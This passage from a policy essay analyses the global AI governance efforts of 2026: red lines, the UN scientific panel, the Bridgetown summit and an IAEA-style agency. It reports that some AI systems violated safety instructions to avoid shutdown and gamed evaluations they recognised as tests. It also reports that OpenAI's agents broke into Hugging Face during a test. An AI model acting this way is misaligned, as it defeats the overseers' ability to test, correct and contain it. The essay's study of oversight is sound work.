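The rule must then state how much evidence is enough. Suppose examiners give an agent 1,000 chances to copy itself without permission and it never does. They can be 95% confident that it would do so less than about 0.3% of the time. If customers then give it 10 million similar chances, it could still make up to 30,000 unauthorised copies. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million, the examiners would need about 30 million trials without a failure. Even that would not rule out a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, because attackers search for the rare inputs that a random test misses.

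Government safety institutes could run such tests. The FAQ suggests using either their existing international network or a new body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Testers would need access to a model before its release and to records of its use afterwards. A government can order a company on its territory to provide both, so this would be much easier than inspecting nuclear command systems.

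The OECD post wants developers to prove that their systems will not violate the prohibition, and admits that for many current language models "probably they cannot". It responds that nuclear regulators demand a very low risk of failure even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that safe. The principle is reasonable, but applying it strictly would keep many frontier models off the market until someone found a way to provide that proof. This goes far beyond the "lowest common denominator" that the FAQ promises governments. States could agree to the ban quickly and then argue for years about the standard of proof.

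### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The organisers' own plan was more modest than the call. Their FAQ proposed that by the end of 2026, either the General Assembly would adopt a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or willing states would issue a joint statement to start negotiating a treaty. Neither step would have put an enforced rule in place by the deadline.

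Governments do not appear to have reached a general agreement on red lines by December 2026. The campaign held six workshops in five countries in its first six months and talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still pressing for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). When a summit in Barbados ended on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted them to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

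Negotiators had already spent years on one of the FAQ's examples, lethal autonomous weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed to start negotiating limits. The talks are held under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a text. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening this text.

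The companies went a little further in the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November. Its opening line asks for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", according to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers who signed promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to set up ways to interrupt them. The second promise comes close to the FAQ's red line on systems that people cannot shut down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

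### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, a month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical petition. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement had 71,390 signatures in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

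Unlike the red lines call, the statement names what it would ban. Its ban would also apply earlier, since a company would break it by developing the system, whatever the system or its users later did. The statement's preamble mentions human extinction. The red lines call does not, which disappointed a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*; another replied that extinction might be too vague a risk for such a text.

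The statement has no deadline and does not say who would enforce the ban. A developer may not know whether a model is superintelligent until after training it. Draft treaties try to solve this by limiting things that inspectors can measure before training.

The conditions for lifting the ban are also open to dispute. Experts as far apart as LeCun and Yi Zeng would not easily reach a consensus, and the statement doesn't specify how many dissenters it allows or whose support counts as public buy-in. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that only 5% of respondents in the institute's poll supported the status quo, but a poll of Americans doesn't measure opinion in India or Nigeria. Such disputes would keep the statement's ban in force, whereas a dispute over definitions under the red lines call leaves companies free to continue.

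### Do prohibitions matter without definitions and enforcement?

Segerie explained the missing list in a reply to a critic who posts as habryka. The critic had argued that a red line needs a clear trigger for drastic action, and that most of the campaign's examples have none. He invented some bad red lines, such as a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, and said he could not clearly distinguish them from the campaign's own.

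The World Economic Forum article, co-written by the red lines signatory Stuart Russell, accepts part of this. It says a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross and the same everywhere, and admits that some popular candidates don't meet these criteria. Advice on weapons of mass destruction, for example, is hard to define because its usefulness depends on what the user already knows. A paragraph on growing bacteria might be harmless when given to a student but valuable to a terrorist with a laboratory.

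The organisers reply that the call was only a first step and that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold can be useful. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a maximum chance of disaster. A treaty could state the prohibition and let a technical body write and update the tests, which is a good answer to the complaint about vague wording. But the technical body would have little to base its number on, because nobody can yet estimate the behaviour of an AI model the way engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps will fail.

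The organisers agree with their critics that voluntary promises are insufficient. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society wants an independent global institution "with teeth", according to InfoCom. Under the FAQ's proposal, a treaty would set the rules, national governments would license and audit developers, and an international body would verify the results. As proof that this is possible, the FAQ cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no such inspectors and which the Soviet Union secretly violated. Together, the two cases support the critics' view that a ban depends on verification.

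American opposition may be a bigger obstacle than drafting. Transformer predicted at the launch that this opposition would keep the call from having much effect on governance, and so far that prediction looks right. The FAQ points out that middle powers and campaigners achieved the Mine Ban Treaty without the largest military powers. A similar coalition could not inspect an AI developer in California or Beijing, but it could forbid certain uses of AI on its own territory and refuse to admit that developer's products. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. If market access also depended on accepting a red line, a company that refused would lose customers even if its own government never signed.

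## The UN's own programme, from the 2024 advisory report to the Bridgetown summit

Guterres wants a ban on weapons that choose and kill people on their own, but the UN's general programme on AI does not ban anything. Since 2023 the UN has taken advice from experts, set up a scientific panel and a regular conference, and held a summit on AI safety. Its officials have mostly treated safety as one aim alongside economic development and fair access to the technology, and have rarely said which aim should take priority when these conflict.

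### The 2024 advisory report

The programme started from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom Guterres had convened the year before. They warned that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution. But they also worried about "missed uses", the benefits that people never get because they distrust AI or lack the means to use it. Their five guiding principles concern inclusion, the public interest, data, cooperation and international law, and none mentions safety.

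The 2024 advisory report looked at which countries took part in seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain. Seven countries were party to all seven, and 118 were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

The body made seven recommendations, none of which would stop a company from training or releasing a model. It asked for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, and an exchange where standards organisations could work out common definitions of terms such as "safety". To spread the benefits of AI, it proposed a network of training centres, a global fund and a framework for data. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate this work.

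Under the plan for the dialogue, governments would meet twice a year, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. They would also voluntarily tell each other about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

There is a decent argument for pursuing wider access to AI and safety together. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted that developing countries hosted none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models. A government without computers or specialists can hardly test a model for danger, so some of the money spent on access also improves safety. The two aims conflict when there is too little money for both, or when releasing a model more widely would add to the danger.

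### The agency that the experts postponed

The advisory body also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend founding one immediately. It said states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Until then, it preferred a "light, agile structure" that would link existing efforts.

Waiting had practical advantages. Standards organisations had no agreed definition of safety or transparency in 2024, so an agency's inspectors would have had no common standard to apply. States would also have had to negotiate a treaty before inspectors could enter data centres. The report would have been weak support for such a treaty, because the experts spoke only for themselves and their report represents a majority consensus.

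The condition for changing course is the weak point, because unless someone measures how serious and concentrated the risks are, a government that dislikes the idea of an agency can always say the time has not come. An AI attack that killed thousands of people would probably end that argument, but a safety-first policy is meant to ensure action before then.

### From the Compact to a panel of forty scientists

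Member states took up part of the advice in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact at a UN summit. Onmanorama (2026) describes the Compact as a shared vision for an "open, safe, and inclusive digital future". Its commitments included a scientific panel on AI. The Compact is a political text and is not legally binding.

Governments then negotiated for almost a year before the General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the two "building blocks of a new architecture of technology governance", according to UN News (2025). The panel writes an annual report, which governments discuss at the Dialogue's annual meeting.

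*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that the panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. They serve in a personal capacity, and the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, both signed the red lines call. No country has more than two members. The United States and China have two each, together 10% of the seats, although they account for 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The panel is therefore much more representative of the UN than of the AI industry. This may give its findings more weight in Dakar or Bridgetown, but the countries that could act on them most effectively have the least need of a UN panel to inform them about AI.

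The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says it must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It may report that no known method reliably controls autonomous AI agents, but it may not tell governments to ban such agents until a method exists. Bengio is therefore speaking for himself, not for the panel, when he proposes licences and compulsory insurance.

UNRIC's *AI explained*, from the UN's information office for Western Europe, calls the panel's role "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel therefore cannot order a company to hand over its test results or let examiners in. It has to rely on published research and whatever developers choose to share, and they have little reason to share their worst results.

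### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026 and promised a "balanced" analysis. It meant judging the data without a bias towards optimism or pessimism, not trading safety against growth. Such an analysis can still reach alarming conclusions, as parts of the report did.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". People lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and evidence is accumulating that they sometimes do not. In the laboratory, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

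The panel's most important finding for the UN's later proposals is that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and can produce misleading results that favour their own continued operation. An examiner might then certify a model that behaves well only during tests. The common testing standards that the UN has asked for ever since would not solve this problem, because every country could run the same test and get the same misleading result.

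The report also warned that interactions between several agents could create new risks. An example came ten days after the report's launch, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after sharing login details and encouragement on a message board. The panel did not predict that particular attack.

Much of the report covers subjects other than catastrophic risk. Its examples of AI's benefits include the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, which more than 3 million researchers use, and tools in local languages that help health workers in poor areas give better care. The panel also mentions harms such as sexual images of children made with AI and deaths linked to chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes. The executive summary lists such harms alongside the catastrophic risks without ranking them. That suits a scientific body, since a ranking would depend partly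 on values, but it means the summary contains no instruction for governments to put catastrophe first.

"My message to governments is simple: do not wait," Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News (2026).

### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva the following week, on 6 and 7 July. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, ran it with UNESCO and Gill's office. The United Nations states that the Dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body", and GDN Online reported that the meeting was not intended to produce a treaty.

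It did bring in countries that other forums had left out. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. That largely answers the 2024 complaint, at least about attendance.

In his opening speech, Guterres described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that he also told delegates AI could compress decades of development into years and become a "great equalizer". In that account, thorough testing and clear legal responsibility have to come before the benefits. This is fairly close to a safety-first policy, although Guterres did not propose holding back any system that failed a test.

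Later in July, in Shanghai, he again made safety one priority among several, naming international safety standards alongside more capacity in developing countries and a smaller environmental footprint. He set a much stricter rule for children, saying that no AI system should reach a child "before it has been proven safe", according to UN News. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators do with new medicines. For everyone else, he asked governments to adopt common approaches to testing and risk management, which leaves open what happens to a system that nobody has proved safe.

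Some campaigners in Geneva wanted a different emphasis. Two civil-society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, used their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* to ask for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights, development and respect for the planet's limits. A UN programme has to keep the support of such groups and their governments, which helps to explain why UN officials seldom rank safety above everything else.

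### The Bridgetown summit

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held the one-day Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, hosted by Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley.

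More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, universities and campaign groups took part, in person or online. The advance list of participants included ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the scientific panel, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected experts from China. The agenda left out military uses of AI, so the discussions did not cover some of the most dangerous systems that governments control.

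Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her country to have a "kill switch" for shutting off a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale.

A kill switch would help if a model that Barbadian hospitals or banks had bought began to malfunction, but it would do nothing against an agent attacking from a server in another country, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Compensation would protect against more, because it would give AI companies a reason to be careful wherever their agents run. But Barbados would have to win its case and collect the money from a foreign company, probably with the help of that company's home state.

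Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, voiced both of the UN's aims in a video message. He said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

The hosts' closing text is called the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, but the requests Xinhua reported from it are for governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of the chips that run AI models. They supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, an aim that Finland and Norway had already put to other governments.

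A brief that the scientific panel published the day before makes the best case for linking capacity with safety. AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. For example, a model that refuses to encourage a suicidal user when tested in English might fail the same test in a creole that none of the testers speaks. Only people who know the language can discover this, and they need computers and training. However, this argument supports spending on local testing much more than spending on AI in general.

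### A framework within a year

At the summit, Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. The UN News Service reported that it would have six elements. Countries would share safety measures, test models in similar ways, set clear standards and require a basic level of openness. Independent bodies would evaluate and oversee advanced models, and countries that could not manage this alone would get help.

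Independent evaluation is the most demanding of the six elements. If an outside examiner could test a frontier model before its release and publish the results, the developer would no longer be the only judge of its own product. But none of the six specifies who could stop a release after a bad result, so an evaluation would only be a warning.

Guterres also wanted countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses. The idea comes from fields such as aviation, where a report on one airline's faulty part can prevent a crash at another. In AI, a company whose agents escaped a test, even harmlessly, would tell its competitors and foreign governments how the agents got out. A company might fear embarrassment or lawsuits, and some details would help attackers, so the framework would need rules on what to report and who may read it.

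The call came in two versions. The hosts asked member states to "begin discussions" on the framework. Guterres asked them to develop it within the next year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A government could meet the hosts' request by sending a diplomat to a meeting in 2027 and still miss Guterres's deadline that November.

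Gill said the framework should help each country build its own ways of assessing and managing risk. He pointed out that rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. Even if finished, the framework would not be a treaty. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres told the summit he did not assume a one-size-fits-all model, and that he asked for comparable assessments and common terminology.

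If examiners in Kenya and Brazil measure the same abilities in the same way, each country can use the other's results, and a developer doesn't have to repeat every test. This approach also avoids an argument over whose law should apply. But countries with comparable assessments can still accept different levels of risk. If two countries agree that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping an untrained user make a dangerous virus, the framework would let one ban the model and the other approve it. A virus made with the model in the second country could then spread to the first.

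### What falls to the next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. When he spoke in Bridgetown, governments had not yet chosen his successor, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. He said he would advise his successor to pay close attention to the control of AI.

Guterres's successor inherits a deadline but no negotiating text that governments have accepted. The next session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, falls halfway between the Bridgetown summit and the date by which Guterres wanted the framework. The panel's next annual report is due for the same session, so the session would be a natural place to discuss a draft.

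Funding is also unresolved. The UN-backed network for building AI capacity already has 27 centres in five regions, roughly as the advisory body recommended in 2024. Guterres has proposed a global fund for such work, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* points out that the Bridgetown declaration names no donors. The fund and the testing regime could compete for the same contributions. If only the fund attracts donors, poor countries will get more AI without the means to examine it.

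A Secretary-General can convene governments, commission drafts and speak publicly about governments that stay away, but cannot adopt a framework or tax anyone to pay for it. Article 99 of the UN Charter also allows the Secretary-General to bring a threat to international peace to the attention of the Security Council, which then decides what to do.

### Does evidence have to come before rules?

The bodies in this programme have only advisory powers. Berliner Zeitung stressed that the Bridgetown text was a political appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. In 2024 the UN's own advisers had complained that compliance with AI principles "often rests on voluntarism", but their seven recommendations left compliance voluntary.

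In partial reply, the panel's co-chairs describe their report as a common baseline that every government can draw on, according to Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Guterres made a similar argument earlier in 2026, saying that without such a baseline, countries would end up with incompatible policies and technical standards, which would raise costs and weaken safety (Islands Business' *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count* quotes the speech). On this view, states cannot write a sensible binding rule until they agree on what the danger is and how to measure it.

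Climate policy offers some support for the idea that shared evidence helps bring governments to negotiate. Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, only two years after the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the models for the AI panel. But the evidence did not persuade them to include binding limits on emissions in the convention, and global emissions kept rising.

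AI also leaves less time. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 3 to 8 times longer in the year Guterres allowed for the framework, and 9 to 45 times longer in the roughly 22 months between the advisory body's report and the panel's first one. A trend in one kind of task is weak evidence about AI in general, but taking nearly two years to produce a first assessment is slow by comparison.

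The panel called this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to make them. This is a serious problem for the claim that evidence must always come first. Waiting for better evidence is usually wise when a mistake can be reversed, but if the possible mistake is a permanent loss of control, a government that waits for proof may get it only when control has already been lost.

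Access to some of the evidence also depends on rules, because developers hold the most useful records, such as logs of what their agents did and results from unreleased models. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR's investigators saw such records only because OpenAI gave them access. A binding duty to report serious incidents and admit independent examiners would give the panel much more evidence, and it could be introduced without waiting for the panel to settle how likely a catastrophe is. The proposed framework includes both measures, but each country would decide whether to make them compulsory. They would achieve the most in the United States and China, where companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

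## The 2026 call by heads of government for an international AI institution

In September 2026, two months before the Bridgetown summit, a group of national leaders called for a permanent international institution for the most capable AI systems, a step the UN's own advisers had postponed. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal at UN headquarters on 21 September.

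Støre had explained his reasons a few days earlier in an interview with the news agency NTB, which appeared in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. He then wrote to other leaders. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that he would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*.

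### The three demands

The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The signatories then make three demands:

1. Companies should develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
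2. Governments and regional organisations should further develop and coordinate common standards and be more open, which includes sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation they can trust.
3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It should be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

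The word "mandatory" is odd in a demand addressed to companies, which can promise to test their models but cannot make the tests compulsory. Only governments can do that, and the signatories did not promise to pass a law requiring the tests in their own countries.

Testing before release would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which the text alludes to without naming the company, because OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. To prevent a repeat, the safety protocols would have to cover how developers isolate and supervise models during testing.

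The third demand is the most ambitious, but its verbs are weak. A government can "explore" an institution just by sending a diplomat to a meeting about it, and an institution could "enable" verification by sending inspectors or merely by publishing a manual for them. A news agency report, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, describes a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks, which is more than the leaders requested. Stubb went further than the joint text by encouraging UN members to act so that such bodies would exist, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

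### No pause, no thresholds, no binding duty

InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose to concentrate on managing the risks and not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Støre's own position seems stricter. He said in the Finnish press release that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. That means slowing down if control is falling behind, but the joint text doesn't include this conclusion.

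Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders also left the capability thresholds undefined. Such thresholds are difficult to define. Suppose states agree to meet when a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and in tests a model succeeds in 1 attempt out of 20. Although the model fails 95% of the time, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The threshold would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, as well as the kind of network and the tools available to the model.

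The call is not legally binding and has no deadline or budget. It also doesn't quite put safety first. The signatories insist on human control, but they justify acting now as a way to "realise AI's potential", and they don't say which aim takes priority if a safety measure delays a valuable system.

These omissions probably helped attract signatures, as the lack of a list did for the red lines call. A government that wants faster growth and one that wants a moratorium can both agree to explore an institution.

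### Who signed

The launch text has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Many reports, including InfoCom's, wrongly gave the figure as "22 countries". Finland has two signatories, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission.

Eleven of the countries are in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers, rather than national leaders, signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates.

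The text remained open for endorsement. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the Dutch government published a version on 22 September from the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission. One more country had apparently joined by then.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the launch list. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* notes that India, Japan and South Korea were also absent. According to Reporter.gr, the countries pressing hardest for global rules mostly use AI that others produce. Like the third state in the invented game about racing, they have to persuade the countries that are racing. Stubb hopes to persuade them, and has said that some guardrails would be in the interest of both Washington and Beijing.

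### The nuclear agency as a model

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Guterres and three founders of OpenAI (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) had already called for a similar body, according to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*.

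The IAEA began work in 1957. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. States keep their nuclear industries, and the agency checks on them by receiving declarations, auditing the accounts, sending inspectors and reporting breaches. It does not own the world's reactors or uranium, unlike the international authority that the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

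#### Declarations

Under a full safeguards agreement, a state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it keeps the material and what those facilities do. An AI agency would need to know which companies in a state are training frontier models, how large their planned training runs are, what their safety tests have found and where they store the finished models.

Companies hold all this information, so each government would first need a law requiring them to report it. Private ownership does not rule out international inspection. IAEA inspectors can visit reactors owned by Japan's private electricity companies because Japan has agreed to inspections and regulates the companies.

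A more serious problem is that an AI developer may not know the facts it has to declare. An electricity company knows how much uranium it has bought, but OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A developer can declare a model's size before training it, but may discover its most dangerous ability months later.

States can also lie. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq accepted inspections of its declared nuclear material while it ran a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. An AI agency that could examine only declared models would likewise miss any that states kept secret.

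#### Accounting

Nuclear inspectors can check a declaration with simple arithmetic. For each site, they work out how much material is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a site starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 60 kg. It should have 280 kg left. If inspectors measure 271 kg, 9 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough that someone might be able to make a bomb from it, so the state would have to explain the gap. At a site with 3,000 kg, though, a measurement error of 1% would be 30 kg, enough to hide the loss of several bombs' worth. Even nuclear accounting therefore needs to be backed up by cameras and seals.

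With software, the arithmetic doesn't work at all. A developer that has one copy of a model and sends a copy to a data centre abroad still has one, but the equation gives zero. A thief can copy the model without removing anything, and an inspector who finds the declared copy learns nothing about any others. Copies are also easy to hide. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

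AI has no natural unit to replace the kilogram. Chips and data centres are easier to count, and some draft treaties would have inspectors check them instead. But the agency ultimately cares about what a model can do, which depends partly on the software around it. OpenAI's agents, for instance, were far less likely to attack infrastructure in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. The same weights could therefore be below a threshold in one set-up and far above it in another.

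Bayer (2025) considers the comparison with the IAEA "only partially valid", because AI development is decentralised and moves fast. Speed is a real difficulty. Decentralisation matters less for frontier models, because few companies can train them, but it becomes decisive once a developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them. Bayer still wants an enforceable international body, but one limited to preventing global catastrophe.

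#### Inspections

IAEA inspectors visit sites, measure material and install cameras and tamper-proof seals. Inspectors for an international AI institution would test models, read training records and check developers' security.

The nuclear comparison is most useful for model testing, because some governments already do it. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) points out that government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. He asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. The UN has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and he wants to give it some, modeled on the IAEA's presence in nuclear facilities. He thinks developers have a reason to cooperate because an evaluation gives them a credential they can cite.

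That incentive is strongest for developers that expect a good result, while those that expect a bad one can decline or delay a voluntary test. An international inspectorate would need a right to examine a model even when this was inconvenient for the developer.

Testing an AI model is also less reliable than weighing plutonium in a nuclear inspection. The UN's scientific panel warned that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Inspectors could compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. They would have to do this repeatedly, because a developer can change a model or give it new tools between visits.

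Inspection also creates a risk of leaks, because a copy of a dangerous model taken away for examination is as dangerous as the original. Inspectors should therefore work on the developer's computers wherever possible, although this makes it easier for the developer to control what they see.

#### Referral

If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's statute provides for its board to report the state to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency cannot impose UN sanctions itself. The board referred North Korea to the Council in 1993, but the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

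An AI agency could refer breaches in the same way, though the Council's permanent members could again veto any sanctions. A model that can copy itself to foreign servers also leaves much less time for diplomacy than a bomb programme that takes years.

The institution proposed in the September call would instead convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold, even if nobody had broken a rule. If testers found that a new model could break into most hospital networks, the institution could call a meeting within days. Governments would share ways to protect their hospitals and ask the developer's home state to delay the release. The home state could refuse, but the others would still have been warned. States would find it harder to agree on an accusation of wrongdoing, and it might come too late.

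#### The exempt powers

The largest flaw in the nuclear model is that the IAEA could never control the leading nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. It exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the Security Council's permanent members, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose.

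An exact copy of the IAEA's inspection system would let inspectors into Finland and Kenya, but not into companies in the United States and China unless those two countries separately offered access. The IAEA's system at least slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. But much of the danger from frontier AI is in the countries that already lead in developing it, so the agency the heads of government called for would have to inspect its strongest members on the same terms as everyone else, which the IAEA has not done.

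### Two earlier proposals

The Elders, a group of former presidents and other retired leaders, also took the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their models. In 2023 they encouraged one or more countries to request through the General Assembly that the International Law Commission draft a treaty for a new AI safety agency. The Commission is a UN body of 34 legal experts that helps write and clarify international law.

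The Elders gave governments a clearer first step than the 2026 call does. The General Assembly can make the request without risk of a veto, and governments would then have a text to debate. The Elders also said that no existing agency had the mandate and expertise for the task, whereas the 2026 signatories want to build on existing mechanisms before considering a new one.

The drawback is that this process can be slow. The Commission's work on the International Criminal Court is an encouraging precedent because it led to a functioning institution, but that took 13 years. The Assembly asked the Commission to take up the idea in 1989, the Commission finished its draft in 1994, states adopted a treaty in 1998, and the court opened in 2002. An AI agency that took as long from 2023 would open in 2036. States could negotiate faster in an emergency, but lawyers would still need technical experts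 to help decide what an AI inspector should measure.

Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, proposed an International Data-Based Systems Agency in *AI Needs UN Oversight*, published by Project Syndicate in April 2024. This UN agency would promote safe and peaceful uses of AI, ensure respect for human rights and help decide which AI products may go on the market.

A say in market approval would give the agency real power, because it could keep a product from customers until its maker had fixed it. Under the 2026 call, by contrast, states would meet after a model had crossed a threshold. For many medicines in the European Union, a specialist agency examines the drug and the Commission authorises it. "Help determine" could mean a similar arrangement for AI, in which the UN agency advises and each government decides.

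Kirchschläger's agency would also deal with harms that concern critics of the safety-first argument, such as products that discriminate. This broader scope might do more good, but it would make the agency far harder to staff than a narrow one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that examiners work 46 weeks a year and companies submit 10,000 products a year, each taking two examiners four weeks. The agency would need about 1,700 examiners. If it examined only 30 frontier models a year, with 20 examiners spending eight weeks on each, it would need about 100.

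Market approval does not cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally, for example to help build its next model. This gap matters a great deal for loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, not serving a customer, so an agency that examined only products would have had no reason to look at it.

### Should states license developers at home first?

The Future of Life Institute objects that governments should act at home, without waiting for an agency. Its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' appeals on 24 September but said that the situation required practical solutions. He wanted every country to take four steps immediately:

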